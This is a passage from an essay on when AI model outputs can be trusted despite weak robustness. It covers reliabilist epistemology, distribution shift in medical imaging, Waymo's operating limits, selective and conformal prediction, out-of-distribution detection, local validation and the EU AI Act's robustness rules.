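Philosophers use standard examples to show how a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge, and Vandenburgh applies them to AI models. In the simplest example, someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 and believes it is 8:14, which happens to be the time. The belief is true and clocks are usually reliable, but if the person had looked a minute later, the belief would have been false.

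In the Blue Bus case, a bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence about who owns it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus in every such case would be right about 80% of the time. Yet most people think a court should look for a witness before punishing the company, because the figure has no direct connection to this crash. A model can also have a good record because of a base rate alone. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that reports "healthy" for everyone is right 98% of the time without using any information about individual patients.

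The fake barn case shows how surroundings can undermine a method that works elsewhere. A driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. Her eyesight is good and she correctly believes it is a barn, but she would have believed the same about any of the fakes. On the usual interpretation, she doesn't know it is a barn.

Vandenburgh's closest parallel is a detector that recognises Covid-19 but mistakes a related disease, SARS, for Covid-19. Suppose it diagnoses Covid-19 in every patient who has either disease and makes no other mistakes. The table shows its results for 1,000 patients at each of two invented hospitals.

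| | Hospital with few SARS patients | Hospital with many SARS patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with Covid-19 | 198 | 120 |
| Patients with SARS | 2 | 80 |
| Share of Covid-19 diagnoses that are correct | 99% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.8% | 92% |

At the second hospital, even the 120 correct diagnoses are unsafe, because each of those patients could easily have been someone with SARS. As in the earlier prevalence example, a 90% minimum for overall accuracy would not catch the problem, since overall accuracy is 92%.

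Vandenburgh holds that a model must be robust to the shifts that people expect in its use, not to all possible shifts, so he doesn't conclude that the detector must handle SARS everywhere. He applies the same limit to deliberate attacks. Visitors to an ordinary zoo can know that they are looking at zebras, even though people can mistake a mule painted with stripes for one. Similarly, a model needs to resist attacks only where attacks are likely, and a hospital can sometimes make them unlikely by controlling who has access to its images. Models that read public social media posts may have to be more resistant, because nobody can control their inputs in this way.

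This conclusion matches the context-bound reading, but it depends on which situations count as nearby. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if it is likely enough, given the model's output. With a threshold of 5%, SARS is a distant possibility at the first hospital, where 1% of the patients the model diagnoses with Covid-19 actually have SARS, and a nearby one at the second, where 40% do.

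However, if likelihood were the only test of nearness, some of the cases that the argument was meant to exclude would pass. The program that reports "healthy" for everyone would pass, because the probability of disease is only 2%. So would a verdict against Blue Bus if the company ran 99% of the city's buses. To exclude these cases, Vandenburgh needs another requirement, such as a connection between the output and the facts about the particular patient or crash. Likelihood alone provides little more than the rate at which the model's positive results are correct in one hospital.

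### A range around each input

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, keeps the idea that reliability justifies belief but changes how to measure it. Reliability is a ratio:

beliefs that the process gets right ÷ all beliefs that the process produces

How reliable a model is depends on which cases are counted. Philosophers have usually counted every case in the actual world, or in some set of possible worlds. Buijsman argues that this would make virtually every AI model unreliable. He cites a test in which a vision model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses. For example, it identified an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Since people can surely be justified in believing such a model about an upright bus, he concludes that only a smaller range of cases should count.

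One way to choose the range is to count only *normal circumstances*. The philosopher Peter Graham defines these as the circumstances in which a process acquired its function, much as Simion and Kelp do. Buijsman considers several ways to apply this to AI and rejects them all:

- The training data can leave out perfectly ordinary cases, such as a stop sign with pieces of tape on it.
- The designers' intentions can be too ambitious or too modest. The language model GPT-3 turned out to be good at tasks that its designers probably hadn't planned for.
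- The everyday meaning of "normal" can include groups for which the model works very differently.

He objects to *typical inputs*, meaning those a model could easily receive, for much the same reason he objects to the everyday meaning of "normal". Some programs that identify gender from photographs were about 99% accurate for white men but as little as 65% accurate for the group on which they did worst. If 80% of typical users were white men and 20% were from that group, overall accuracy would be about 92%. Judged by this figure, every output would look equally well justified, although the program would misidentify about 35% of people in the second group.

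Buijsman instead judges each output by similar cases. The inputs should differ from the actual one only in small and plausible ways, such as a slightly wider face but not one with a third eye. The outputs should also have similar content. To judge an output of "hammer", one would count the times the model reported a hammer and the times it missed one. At Westlea, an image from a portable machine would therefore be judged by the model's 71% score on other portable images, and an image from a fixed machine by its 91% score on other fixed-machine images.

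This use of "local" differs from the local reading of the claim about robustness, which concerns a place and a time. Buijsman's range consists of inputs that resemble the actual one, wherever and whenever they occur. On the local reading, mistaking SARS for Covid-19 doesn't count against the detector at a hospital that never sees SARS. But if X-rays of the two diseases look almost the same, Buijsman's range might include SARS images even there, unless their absence from the hospital makes them implausible.

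He also requires that a model's success in this range not be accidental. Someone whose first barn was yellow might believe that every yellow building is a barn. If all the yellow buildings nearby happen to be barns, she will keep being right by luck. Buijsman thinks calibration, which for a model means fitting it to its training data, can make success non-accidental, but he leaves a full account for later. Training is a weak safeguard against shortcuts, since training on Eastmoor's X-rays could be how a model learned to rely on the small markers that staff add. The requirement to handle similar inputs is more useful here, because removing the marker from an X-ray is a small and plausible change.

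### What counts as similar

Both Buijsman and Vandenburgh need a measure of similarity, and neither has one that works for X-rays. Buijsman mentions a formula that divides the difference between two cases on each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adds up the results. Suppose two loan applicants differ by 5 years in age and £10,000 in income, and the typical variation is 10 years and £20,000. The distance between them is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

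This works less well for images. As Vandenburgh points out, moving a patient by a few centimetres can change the colour of most of the pixels while barely changing the situation. Two identical images can also come from very different situations, for example if a hacker alters a healthy patient's X-ray to look exactly like that of someone with Covid-19. He concludes that no technical measure of distance can simply replace judgements about what could easily have happened. Hospital staff can often make these judgements better than the seller, because they know which machines are in use and which patients each one serves.

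The choice of group raises a similar difficulty, which philosophers call the *generality problem*. Believing a model's output can be classed as many types of process, each with a different reliability. Suppose a doctor at Westlea believes the X-ray model's output for a portable image. The model is right 81% of the time at Westlea, but only 71% of the time on portable images. The case may also belong to a narrower type, such as portable images of elderly patients taken at night, for which nobody has a figure.

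Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve the problem because, as Buijsman notes, if every factor that affects accuracy justifies a further split, the groups shrink until each contains only correct answers or only wrong ones. He discusses a person who multiplies numbers by adding them. This method gives the right answer for 2 × 2, so it is perfectly reliable if that is the only case in the group, but it is still a bad way to multiply. Buijsman therefore requires a group of reasonable size, chosen without looking at where the method succeeds.

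Small groups also make a record less informative. Eastmoor's 2,000 X-rays gave a margin of error of 3 percentage points, but with a group of 50 the margin is 19 points, so a model that scored 90% in that group could have a true accuracy as low as 71%. A hospital can limit this problem by choosing a few groups before the test, based on features that staff can recognise and have reason to think matter, such as the type of machine.

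These difficulties affect all three accounts. Computational reliabilism needs a group of past uses over which to measure reliability, and Vandenburgh's threshold depends on how people divide up the possible errors. Suppose that 4% of Covid-19 diagnoses go to patients with SARS and another 4% to patients with influenza. Each error rate is below a threshold of 5%, but if both diseases are counted as "some disease other than Covid-19", the combined rate of 8% is above it.

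### Where the three accounts agree

For Westlea, all three accounts lead to much the same conclusion, that Eastmoor's 94% doesn't justify believing the model about a portable image. Under computational reliabilism, justification depends on how reliable the model is at Westlea. For Vandenburgh, it depends on whether the model could easily have been wrong about this patient, and for Buijsman, on how the model does on similar images. A meaningless diagnosis for a picture of static wouldn't count against an X-ray model on any of these accounts. So even philosophers who base justification on reliability accept something like step 2, and none of these accounts supports the unrestricted reading.

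They disagree more about the fake barns. Vandenburgh thinks the driver lacks knowledge because of the fakes around her. Buijsman thinks an experienced observer can still be justified in believing she sees a barn, as long as the area with the fakes is small, because the range he uses includes similar barns elsewhere. The two positions are compatible, since a belief can be justified without being knowledge. But the same situation would be a problem for a hospital. A detector with an excellent worldwide record could still be wrong about 40% of the patients it diagnoses with Covid-19 in one town, and its success elsewhere would not help those patients.

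The accounts are less useful for choosing between the context-bound and local readings over time. Safety concerns a belief that someone holds now. If Eastmoor's portable machines arrive in spring, today's diagnoses are no less safe. Vandenburgh's conclusion that a model must be robust to expected shifts follows only if the hospital means to keep believing its diagnoses after those shifts. Whether it does depends, as before, on how long the hospital has committed to the model.

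### When an output is only evidence

Much of Vandenburgh's argument depends on its first premise, that trusting an output means treating it as sufficient for belief. He accepts that people can also use an output as one factor among several. Durán and Jongsma think doctors should do this. They distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it, which also requires medical judgement and consideration of the patient's values.

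One of their examples also casts doubt on the idea that people must know something before acting on it. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups are trying to keep the baby safe, and neither knows whether the baby will develop sepsis. Requiring doctors to act only on what they know seems too strict, because it would make the first group's decision improper.

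The knowledge requirement would be hard for the X-ray model to meet even at Eastmoor. If the model is wrong about 6 of every 100 images and nothing distinguishes those 6 from the rest, any of its readings could easily have been wrong. A minimum accuracy of 90% therefore makes more sense where a doctor has other evidence than where the model's reading is final.

A doctor who uses a model's outputs as evidence still needs the model to perform well where she uses it, because she has to decide how much weight to give them. A doctor who gave the Covid-19 detector's diagnoses the same weight whether SARS was rare or common would make bad decisions in at least one of the two hospitals. A doctor can work with a less accurate model than Vandenburgh requires, but only if she has a good idea of how accurate it is for her own patients.

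Calling an output "evidence" also doesn't guarantee that people treat it that way. Buijsman points to research on human supervisors of AI systems who merely approve the outputs and often miss mistakes. If Westlea's night staff accept every verdict without looking at the image, Vandenburgh's first premise describes them accurately, whatever the hospital's policy.

### Errors that a record doesn't reveal

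Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, object to measuring justification only by counting errors. They imagine a cancer specialist who is right in 950 of every 1,000 cases and an AI system that is right in 990. The specialist judges that a patient can have chemotherapy, and the system judges that she can't. If only the number of errors matters, the system's judgement is better justified.

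An example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys raises doubts about whether a good record is enough for trust. A man named Roger looks at photographs of cubes and nearly always identifies them correctly, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that even such a rare mistake should shake people's confidence in all of Roger's judgements about cubes. People can usually ignore this problem when judging human experts, because they make the same kinds of mistake themselves and know roughly what to expect.

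Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a *strange error* as one that would seem wildly wrong to anyone who knew the right answer and that results from a change in the input that people wouldn't notice or would consider irrelevant. Attackers can cause these errors, but these errors also occur with ordinary photographs. A system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases has much more room to be wildly wrong than a model that answers only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It might diagnose a brain tumour as meningitis because of some obscure pattern in a scan.

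Rare errors can easily be missing from a record. If each case has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a strange error, a test on 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Even finding one might not help anyone predict the next, because people and models group things differently. A developer who saw a cube labelled as a hippopotamus wouldn't know which other objects the model would mislabel.

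Vandenburgh replies that strange errors aren't special to machines. A person who mistakes painted papier-mâché for a barn also makes a strange error, given what each is made of. In his view, what matters is how likely an error is where people use the model. This is a good reply to the claim that a single bizarre mistake destroys all justification. If a model calls one cube in 100,000 a hippopotamus, a user has very little reason to doubt its label for the next cube.

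But a less likely error can do more harm. In the chemotherapy example, the specialist makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases and the system makes 10. If the system's errors did more than five times as much harm on average as the specialist's, patients would be worse off with the system despite its better record. So "well enough" in step 2 can't always be defined as a percentage of correct answers, and a hospital should record what kinds of error a model makes as well as how many.

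Humphreys has suggested limiting how strange a model's errors can be. Researchers would agree on a measure of how far an answer is from the truth, and a model would count as reliable only if no input could produce an error beyond a set limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that nobody could confirm that a model met the limit, since a test covers only some inputs. They also argue that the rule might exclude an accurate model that occasionally makes strange errors in favour of a less accurate one that doesn't, which could leave patients worse off.

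Like the unrestricted reading, the proposed limit requires something of every input. The context-bound reading can deal with strange errors differently. Developers and hospitals can foresee that some strange errors will occur, though not which ones, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs hold them responsible for taking this into account. A doctor who examines the patient might notice that meningitis doesn't fit the symptoms, even if nobody finds out what in the scan caused the model's error.

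## Whether a model that is not robust can be trusted within known limits

A doctor can make up for a model's weakness by rejecting a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient's symptoms. Hospitals can also plan for such weaknesses, as Westlea did when it sent its portable images to a radiologist.

This suggests that people can trust a fragile model if they know where it fails and don't use it there. Step 2 of the argument is compatible with this, since it requires good performance only where people rely on the system. Developers and users can restrict where the model is used, let it decline to answer, detect unfamiliar inputs, or keep testing it in the settings where people use it.

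### Restricting where a system works

Engineers use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which they intend a car to drive itself. These conditions can include areas, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Developers choose them and test the car in them. Once the car is in service, its software or the company's staff have to check whether the conditions still hold. If they don't, the car must refuse the trip, stop somewhere safe or hand over to a person.

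Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, works within limits of this kind. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that it runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas but had offered them on freeways in only five. California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides where the cars may go in the state, and *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (CBS News, 2025) reports that it extended that area to the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo claims to cause 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure comes from driving within these limits, so it isn't evidence of how the cars would drive in a blizzard.

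Some limits are much harder to keep than others. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Transport Topics reported that Waymo then restricted its cars' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur. In May another empty car stopped in deep water in Atlanta. According to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*, this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, so a rule based on official warnings would have taken effect too late. Waymo's defect report to the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, which means that a car can recognise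 a limit and still fail to keep to it.

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones, and resumed freeway rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101. Six days later California barred its driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The regulator complained that the new incidents had followed earlier corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued on city streets. The company said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

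The freeway ban replaced a limit that the cars couldn't reliably keep with a cruder one that they could. A construction zone can appear overnight, and a car has to recognise it from signs, cones and lights, whereas freeways are already on its map. Waymo made a similar change for storms. After several cars stalled in heavy rain in the Bay Area in November, it halted service for a day. The following Monday, it stopped service at 4 a.m. because of the forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

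Cruder limits make a system less useful. They may benefit someone who relies on a robotaxi to drive safely whenever it accepts a ride, but not someone who relies on it to get to work every day, including in a storm. Whether the restricted service is trustworthy therefore depends on what people rely on it to do.

### Declining to answer

A model can also signal its limits, as Jones thinks a trustworthy person does. In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and a person handles the other cases. Raising the threshold usually lowers both the share of cases the model answers and its error rate on those cases.

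| Confidence required | Cases answered | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| 80% | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 95% | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |

The hospital chooses the 80% threshold, so radiologists read 200 images a week. The model would have got 44 of those wrong, or 22%. Its confidence is useful because errors are more common among the images it declines than among those it classifies.

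The hospital then replaces its X-ray machines. The model now answers 780 cases and gets 94 of them wrong, or 12%. It would also have been wrong about 26 of the 220 cases it declines, also 12%. Its confidence no longer predicts its mistakes, so declining cases no longer lowers the error rate. Staff who monitored only the share of cases answered would see it fall from 80% to 78% and might think nothing had changed.

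This can happen because a model's confidence comes from the same features as its answers. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, give an example from driving. If the car in the next lane brakes at a crosswalk, there may be a pedestrian whom a self-driving car can't see. Elsewhere, the other driver may just be turning. A model that hasn't learned to separate these contexts can be confidently wrong in either. In their experiments, methods that used a model's uncertainty to choose more training data didn't fix this, probably because the uncertainty estimates were poor. Having people mark which features the model should use in some of the training examples helped more.

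A very cautious threshold doesn't solve the problem either. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that averages a model's outputs over its correct predictions for each class and accepts a new prediction only if it is closer to that average than any known error. The threshold excludes every error in the data used to set it, but a new kind of image could produce an error that is closer still.

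*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the correct one. A hospital that wanted a 90% guarantee could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 999 X-rays with known diagnoses that the model hasn't learned from.
2. Score how badly the model's output fits each correct diagnosis, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
3. Sort the scores and find the 900th smallest.
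4. For each new X-ray, include every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that.

If the new X-ray comes from the same distribution as the other 999, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. The set includes the correct diagnosis if that score is among the first 900, so the chance that it does is 90%. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets will be less informative.

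The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases was equally likely. New machines break this assumption. Statisticians can correct for the change by giving some of the old cases more weight, if they know how much more common each kind of input has become and the answers that go with each input haven't changed. But this can't correct for the introduction of portable machines if none of the 999 images came from one.

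Even without a shift, people can easily misread the guarantee. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients get the set "pneumonia or no pneumonia", which is always correct but useless, and the other 700 get a single diagnosis. All 100 errors that the guarantee permits could then be among those 700, an error rate of 14%.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner whose guarantee can still hold when the distribution of data changes. The learner considers every rule in some class that fits all the training data, and guarantees an answer only where those rules agree. Suppose again that patients are placed on a line from 0 to 1 by how cloudy their lungs look, and that all the training patients up to 0.4 were healthy, all those from 0.7 upwards had pneumonia, and none were in between. Any threshold in the gap fits these data. The rules agree about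 a patient at 0.3 but disagree about one at 0.55, so the learner declines to answer for the second. If 1% of patients at the first hospital and 40% at the next are in the gap, the learner declines far more often at the next hospital but makes no mistakes at either.

This works only if the correct rule is in the class and stays the same. If portable machines make healthy lungs look cloudy, a healthy patient could score 0.8, and every rule would give the same wrong diagnosis.

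### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A hospital could instead add an *out-of-distribution detector*, which checks whether each image resembles the training data. It might use the model's highest confidence in any answer, or the distance between an image and the nearest training images in the model's internal representation. Developers can set the threshold using familiar images alone, for example so that 95% of them pass.

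Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. It will flag 80 unfamiliar images and 45 familiar ones, and miss 20 unfamiliar ones. A flag also doesn't mean the model would have been wrong, since the model may read some unfamiliar images correctly.

The main difficulty is that the detector has to learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs without seeing any examples of them. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined when this is possible. They counted detection as learnable only if a method's performance approaches the best possible as the training data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

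Their first result is that no method can do this for all possible distributions, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose 20% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones look alike, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If unfamiliar images make up 1% of the total, flagging the lookalikes causes false alarms on about 20% of all images, while passing them causes misses on only 0.5%. If unfamiliar images make up half the total, flagging the lookalikes causes false alarms on 10% of all images, while passing them causes misses on 25%. The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar images are, which can't be learned from the training data.

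Removing the overlap doesn't always make detection possible. If the training images are at 0.30 and 0.32 on some scale, an unfamiliar image could be at 0.31, and a finite set of examples always leaves gaps like this. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still impossible for some broad classes of model. For ordinary neural networks, they show that removing the overlap makes detection possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital X-rays is finite, but far too large for a hospital to sample. In a later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they reach similar conclusions about the AUC, which doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

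The theory is more encouraging when unfamiliar inputs differ clearly from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images that differ from the training images in both content and style, though they don't expect one method to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that it is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance apart. A detector can then accept only inputs within that distance of a training example. This rule rejects every unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training data grow.

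A photograph of a cat looks very different from any chest X-ray, so a detector has a good chance of catching it. An image from a portable machine is still a chest X-ray and may be so similar to the training images that a detector misses it. Westlea has an easier solution because image files usually record which machine took them. The hospital's software could use that record to divert the portable images without analysing the pixels.

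Monitoring only a model's inputs cannot reveal concept shift, because only the correct answers change. People need some of the new answers to detect it.

### Testing the model again and again

Some medical researchers think that developers should stop aiming for models that work everywhere. Futoma, Simons and colleagues argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (2020) that overly broad ideas of generalisability can lead people to overlook models that would be useful in particular settings. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, propose that each hospital should do its own testing:

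1. Test the model on the hospital's past records.
2. Run it in *silent mode*, which means recording its outputs and comparing them with what happened to the patients.
3. Adjust the model using those results.
4. Repeat the tests at intervals after the model comes into use.

Many models use information about how a hospital delivers care as well as about patients' bodies. Youssef and colleagues think that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, people should wonder how. They see Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model to each hospital as progress.

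In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues agree that a model's success in one place proves little about how it will do in others, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. One of their examples is EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, it predicted an average risk of 5.6% in 2001, when actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, since its AUC showed no steady decline. But a surgeon who turned patients away above a fixed level of predicted risk would have refused more and more people who could safely have had the operation.

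Van Calster and colleagues want hospitals to test models locally, but they also want more studies across many sites. Doing both is more practical than replacing external validation with local tests. A hospital can't run a silent trial of every product on the market, and results from 20 other hospitals would show how much a product's performance varies. The usual advice is that a local test should include at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group, which means 2,000 to 4,000 patients if 5% have the disease. A clinic that sees 40 patients a week would need one to two years, and conditions might change before it finished.

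Some newer evidence favours local data. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that, in intensive care, simpler models trained only on local data often predicted better than complex ones from outside. But many published models are far from ready for either approach. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviews seven models for an infection that affects people on dialysis. None had been tested in a study that followed new patients forward in time, and the review recommends using them only for research, with local calibration and strict supervision.

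Repeated testing is harder when the correct answers arrive late. A hospital has to wait up to 30 days to check a prediction about whether a patient will return within 30 days. If it discharges 100 patients a day, 3,000 will have left before it has complete results for the first day's group. Meanwhile, staff can monitor the model's inputs, such as the share of portable images, and its outputs, such as the number of alarms. This can reveal a change quickly, but not whether accuracy has fallen.

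An expert can establish some of the correct answers sooner by checking a random sample. Suppose a radiologist checks a random 50 of the cases that the selective X-ray model answers each week, and the hospital investigates if at least four are wrong. At an error rate of 2%, the chance of a false alarm in any week is about 2%. After the error rate shifts to 12%, the hospital has about an 87% chance of noticing in the first week. By the end of that week the model will have given 94 wrong answers, so checking a sample can limit the damage but can't prevent it.

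The sample has to include cases where the model raised no alarm. If doctors order a confirming scan only after an alarm, the records will show many of the false alarms but hardly any of the missed cases. Late results can also mislead, as in the earlier example of the overnight warnings, where successful treatment made correct warnings look false.

### Whether the safeguards must be robust too

All these safeguards can fail in the conditions they are meant to guard against. The new X-ray machines that made the model less accurate also made its confidence useless. Waymo's cars failed to recognise some of the construction zones they were supposed to avoid. Critics can therefore object that known limits only move the need for robustness from the model to whatever keeps the model within its limits.

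Defenders of known limits can reply that noticing a change is often easier than performing well under it. Westlea's software can identify a portable image from the file even if it can't diagnose the patient. Waymo can read a forecast even if its cars can't drive through floods. Checking 50 cases is usually enough to notice that a model's error rate has jumped to 12%, but it is far from enough to show that a repaired model is back at 2%, because even if all 50 were correct, the true error rate could be nearly 6%.

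The reply works best when the safeguard uses different information from the model. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and its safeguard misses 10% of those errors. Then 1% of all cases end in an unnoticed error. If a shift raises the model's error rate to 30% but doesn't affect the safeguard, the figure rises to 3%. If the same shift also makes the safeguard miss 80% of the errors, the figure rises to 24%. A safeguard that relies on the model's own confidence is much more vulnerable to this kind of joint failure than one that relies on a map, a record of the machine or a radiologist who hasn't seen the model's answer.

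Noticing the problem helps only if there is something safe to do next. An X-ray can usually wait for a radiologist, but a car in traffic can't always stop safely. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions that a power cut in San Francisco had stopped Waymo cars in the middle of streets, and that at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis had stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city. Stopping may be safer for passengers than driving on, but a stopped car can block an ambulance.

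People can take over the cases a model declines only if they have time. If a shift leads the X-ray model to decline 600 cases a week instead of 200, the radiologists have three times as many images to read. The model has worked as intended, but the hospital may still have a backlog of seriously ill patients. A large shift is likely to affect many cases at once, so the extra images can arrive just when the radiologists are busiest.

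The objection therefore holds when a safeguard depends on the same features as the model, when it detects a problem only after serious harm, or when nobody can take over. The reply holds when people can check a limit in a simple way that the shift doesn't affect, and have a safe alternative ready. Westlea's rule about portable images meets both conditions as long as the radiologists can keep up. For Waymo, staying off freeways met them better than relying on each car to recognise a closed lane.

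In these favourable cases, a fragile model can be part of a trustworthy system. This supports applying the context-bound reading to the system and counts against applying it to every model. The safeguards still have to work in all the conditions people can reasonably expect, including those in which the model fails.

People keep relying on a model between tests, so repeated local validation may support the local reading less than it seems to, even though each test concerns one place at one time. A hospital that retests every three months and waits another month for results could go four months without noticing a problem. It needs either a model that stays accurate for that long or a faster check, such as the radiologist's weekly sample.

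## How law and standards decide which contexts count

Westlea can decide how often to test its X-ray model, but the seller had to decide much earlier which machines and patients the model should handle. On the context-bound reading, the model should handle the changes that people can reasonably expect, and a seller saves money by expecting few. The European Union's AI Act limits sellers' freedom to do this. Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators had issued non-binding advice such as ethics guidelines, whereas the EU chose binding rules.

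The Act's robustness rules cover *high-risk* systems. These include software for hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market. A *deployer*, such as a hospital, uses the system in its work. The X-ray model would probably be high-risk as a medical device, with its seller as the provider and Westlea as the deployer.

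### What Article 15 requires

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The article adds more specific duties:

- The instructions must state how accurate the system is and by what measure.
- The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its environment or from the people who use it. Backup plans and ways of failing safely can count towards this.
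- If the system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.
- The system must resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves, for example by tampering with its training data or crafting inputs that cause mistakes.

The lifecycle rule goes beyond the local reading, because a system that works well this month could still violate the rule next year. But the rule applies to the whole system rather than the model alone, so a seller could partly comply by having the software automatically send portable images to a radiologist.

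The rule on feedback applies only to models that keep learning after they are sold. In the earlier example of overnight warnings, nurses' extra checks made correct warnings look false. If that model didn't learn after its sale, the rule wouldn't cover the problem, though the general duty to cope with how people interact with the system might.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The Act sets no figure for an appropriate level. The level depends on a system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. The instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements all help to define this purpose. A seller who promises in a brochure that a model reads images from any machine has therefore widened the model's purpose, even if the label is narrower.

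*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from behaviour people could reasonably foresee. The provider must identify and reduce the risks of such misuse, but doesn't have to make the system accurate there. The Act therefore requires the system to perform well in a narrower range of contexts and the provider to limit harm in a wider one.

Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards for the risks that remain and give users the information they need. If the X-ray model's label excludes portable machines but the seller knows that hospitals will use the model with them anyway, a warning in the manual may not be enough, and the software might have to refuse images from those machines.

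Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to suit the people on whom the system is meant to be used. As far as the intended purpose requires, the data must also reflect the system's geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. A model for hospitals across Europe therefore needs more varied data than a model for one hospital. But a provider that excludes a group of patients from the intended purpose does not have to collect representative data about them.

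### A screening tool used on the wrong patients

Suppose a company sells a tool that screens adults' chest X-rays for tuberculosis and detects 92% of cases. A children's ward starts using it, and it detects only 70% there. Who is legally responsible for the lower detection rate depends mainly on which uses the company declared and which it could foresee.

| Situation | Who answers, and for what |
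|---|---|
| The instructions say "adults only", and the company had no reason to expect use on children | Westlea, for not following the instructions |
| The instructions say "adults only", but the company knows that other hospitals use the tool on children | Westlea, as before, and the company if it did too little to reduce the risk |
| The company's brochure says "for all ages" | The company, for the tool's data and performance on children |
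| Another firm modifies the tool and sells it for children | That firm, as the new provider, and the original company if it withholds information |

The first situation may be rare, since a company that sells to general hospitals knows that they treat children. In the last situation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, requires the original company to tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the tool fails, and to give it access for testing.

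A use can also become foreseeable over time. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance after sale, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the systems and report risks. Once Westlea has reported the missed cases, the company can no longer claim that it couldn't foresee use on children, and it has to consider the same risk at its other customers' hospitals.

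This works only if the company monitors the right thing. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies can fit their plans more closely to their products, but they could also record too little. If 5% of the tuberculosis cases were in children, the tool's overall detection rate would fall only from 92% to 90.9%, and a company that tracked only this figure might not investigate.

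The Act doesn't settle whether a child whose tuberculosis went unnoticed receives compensation. That depends on liability law.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as the X-ray model. It cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

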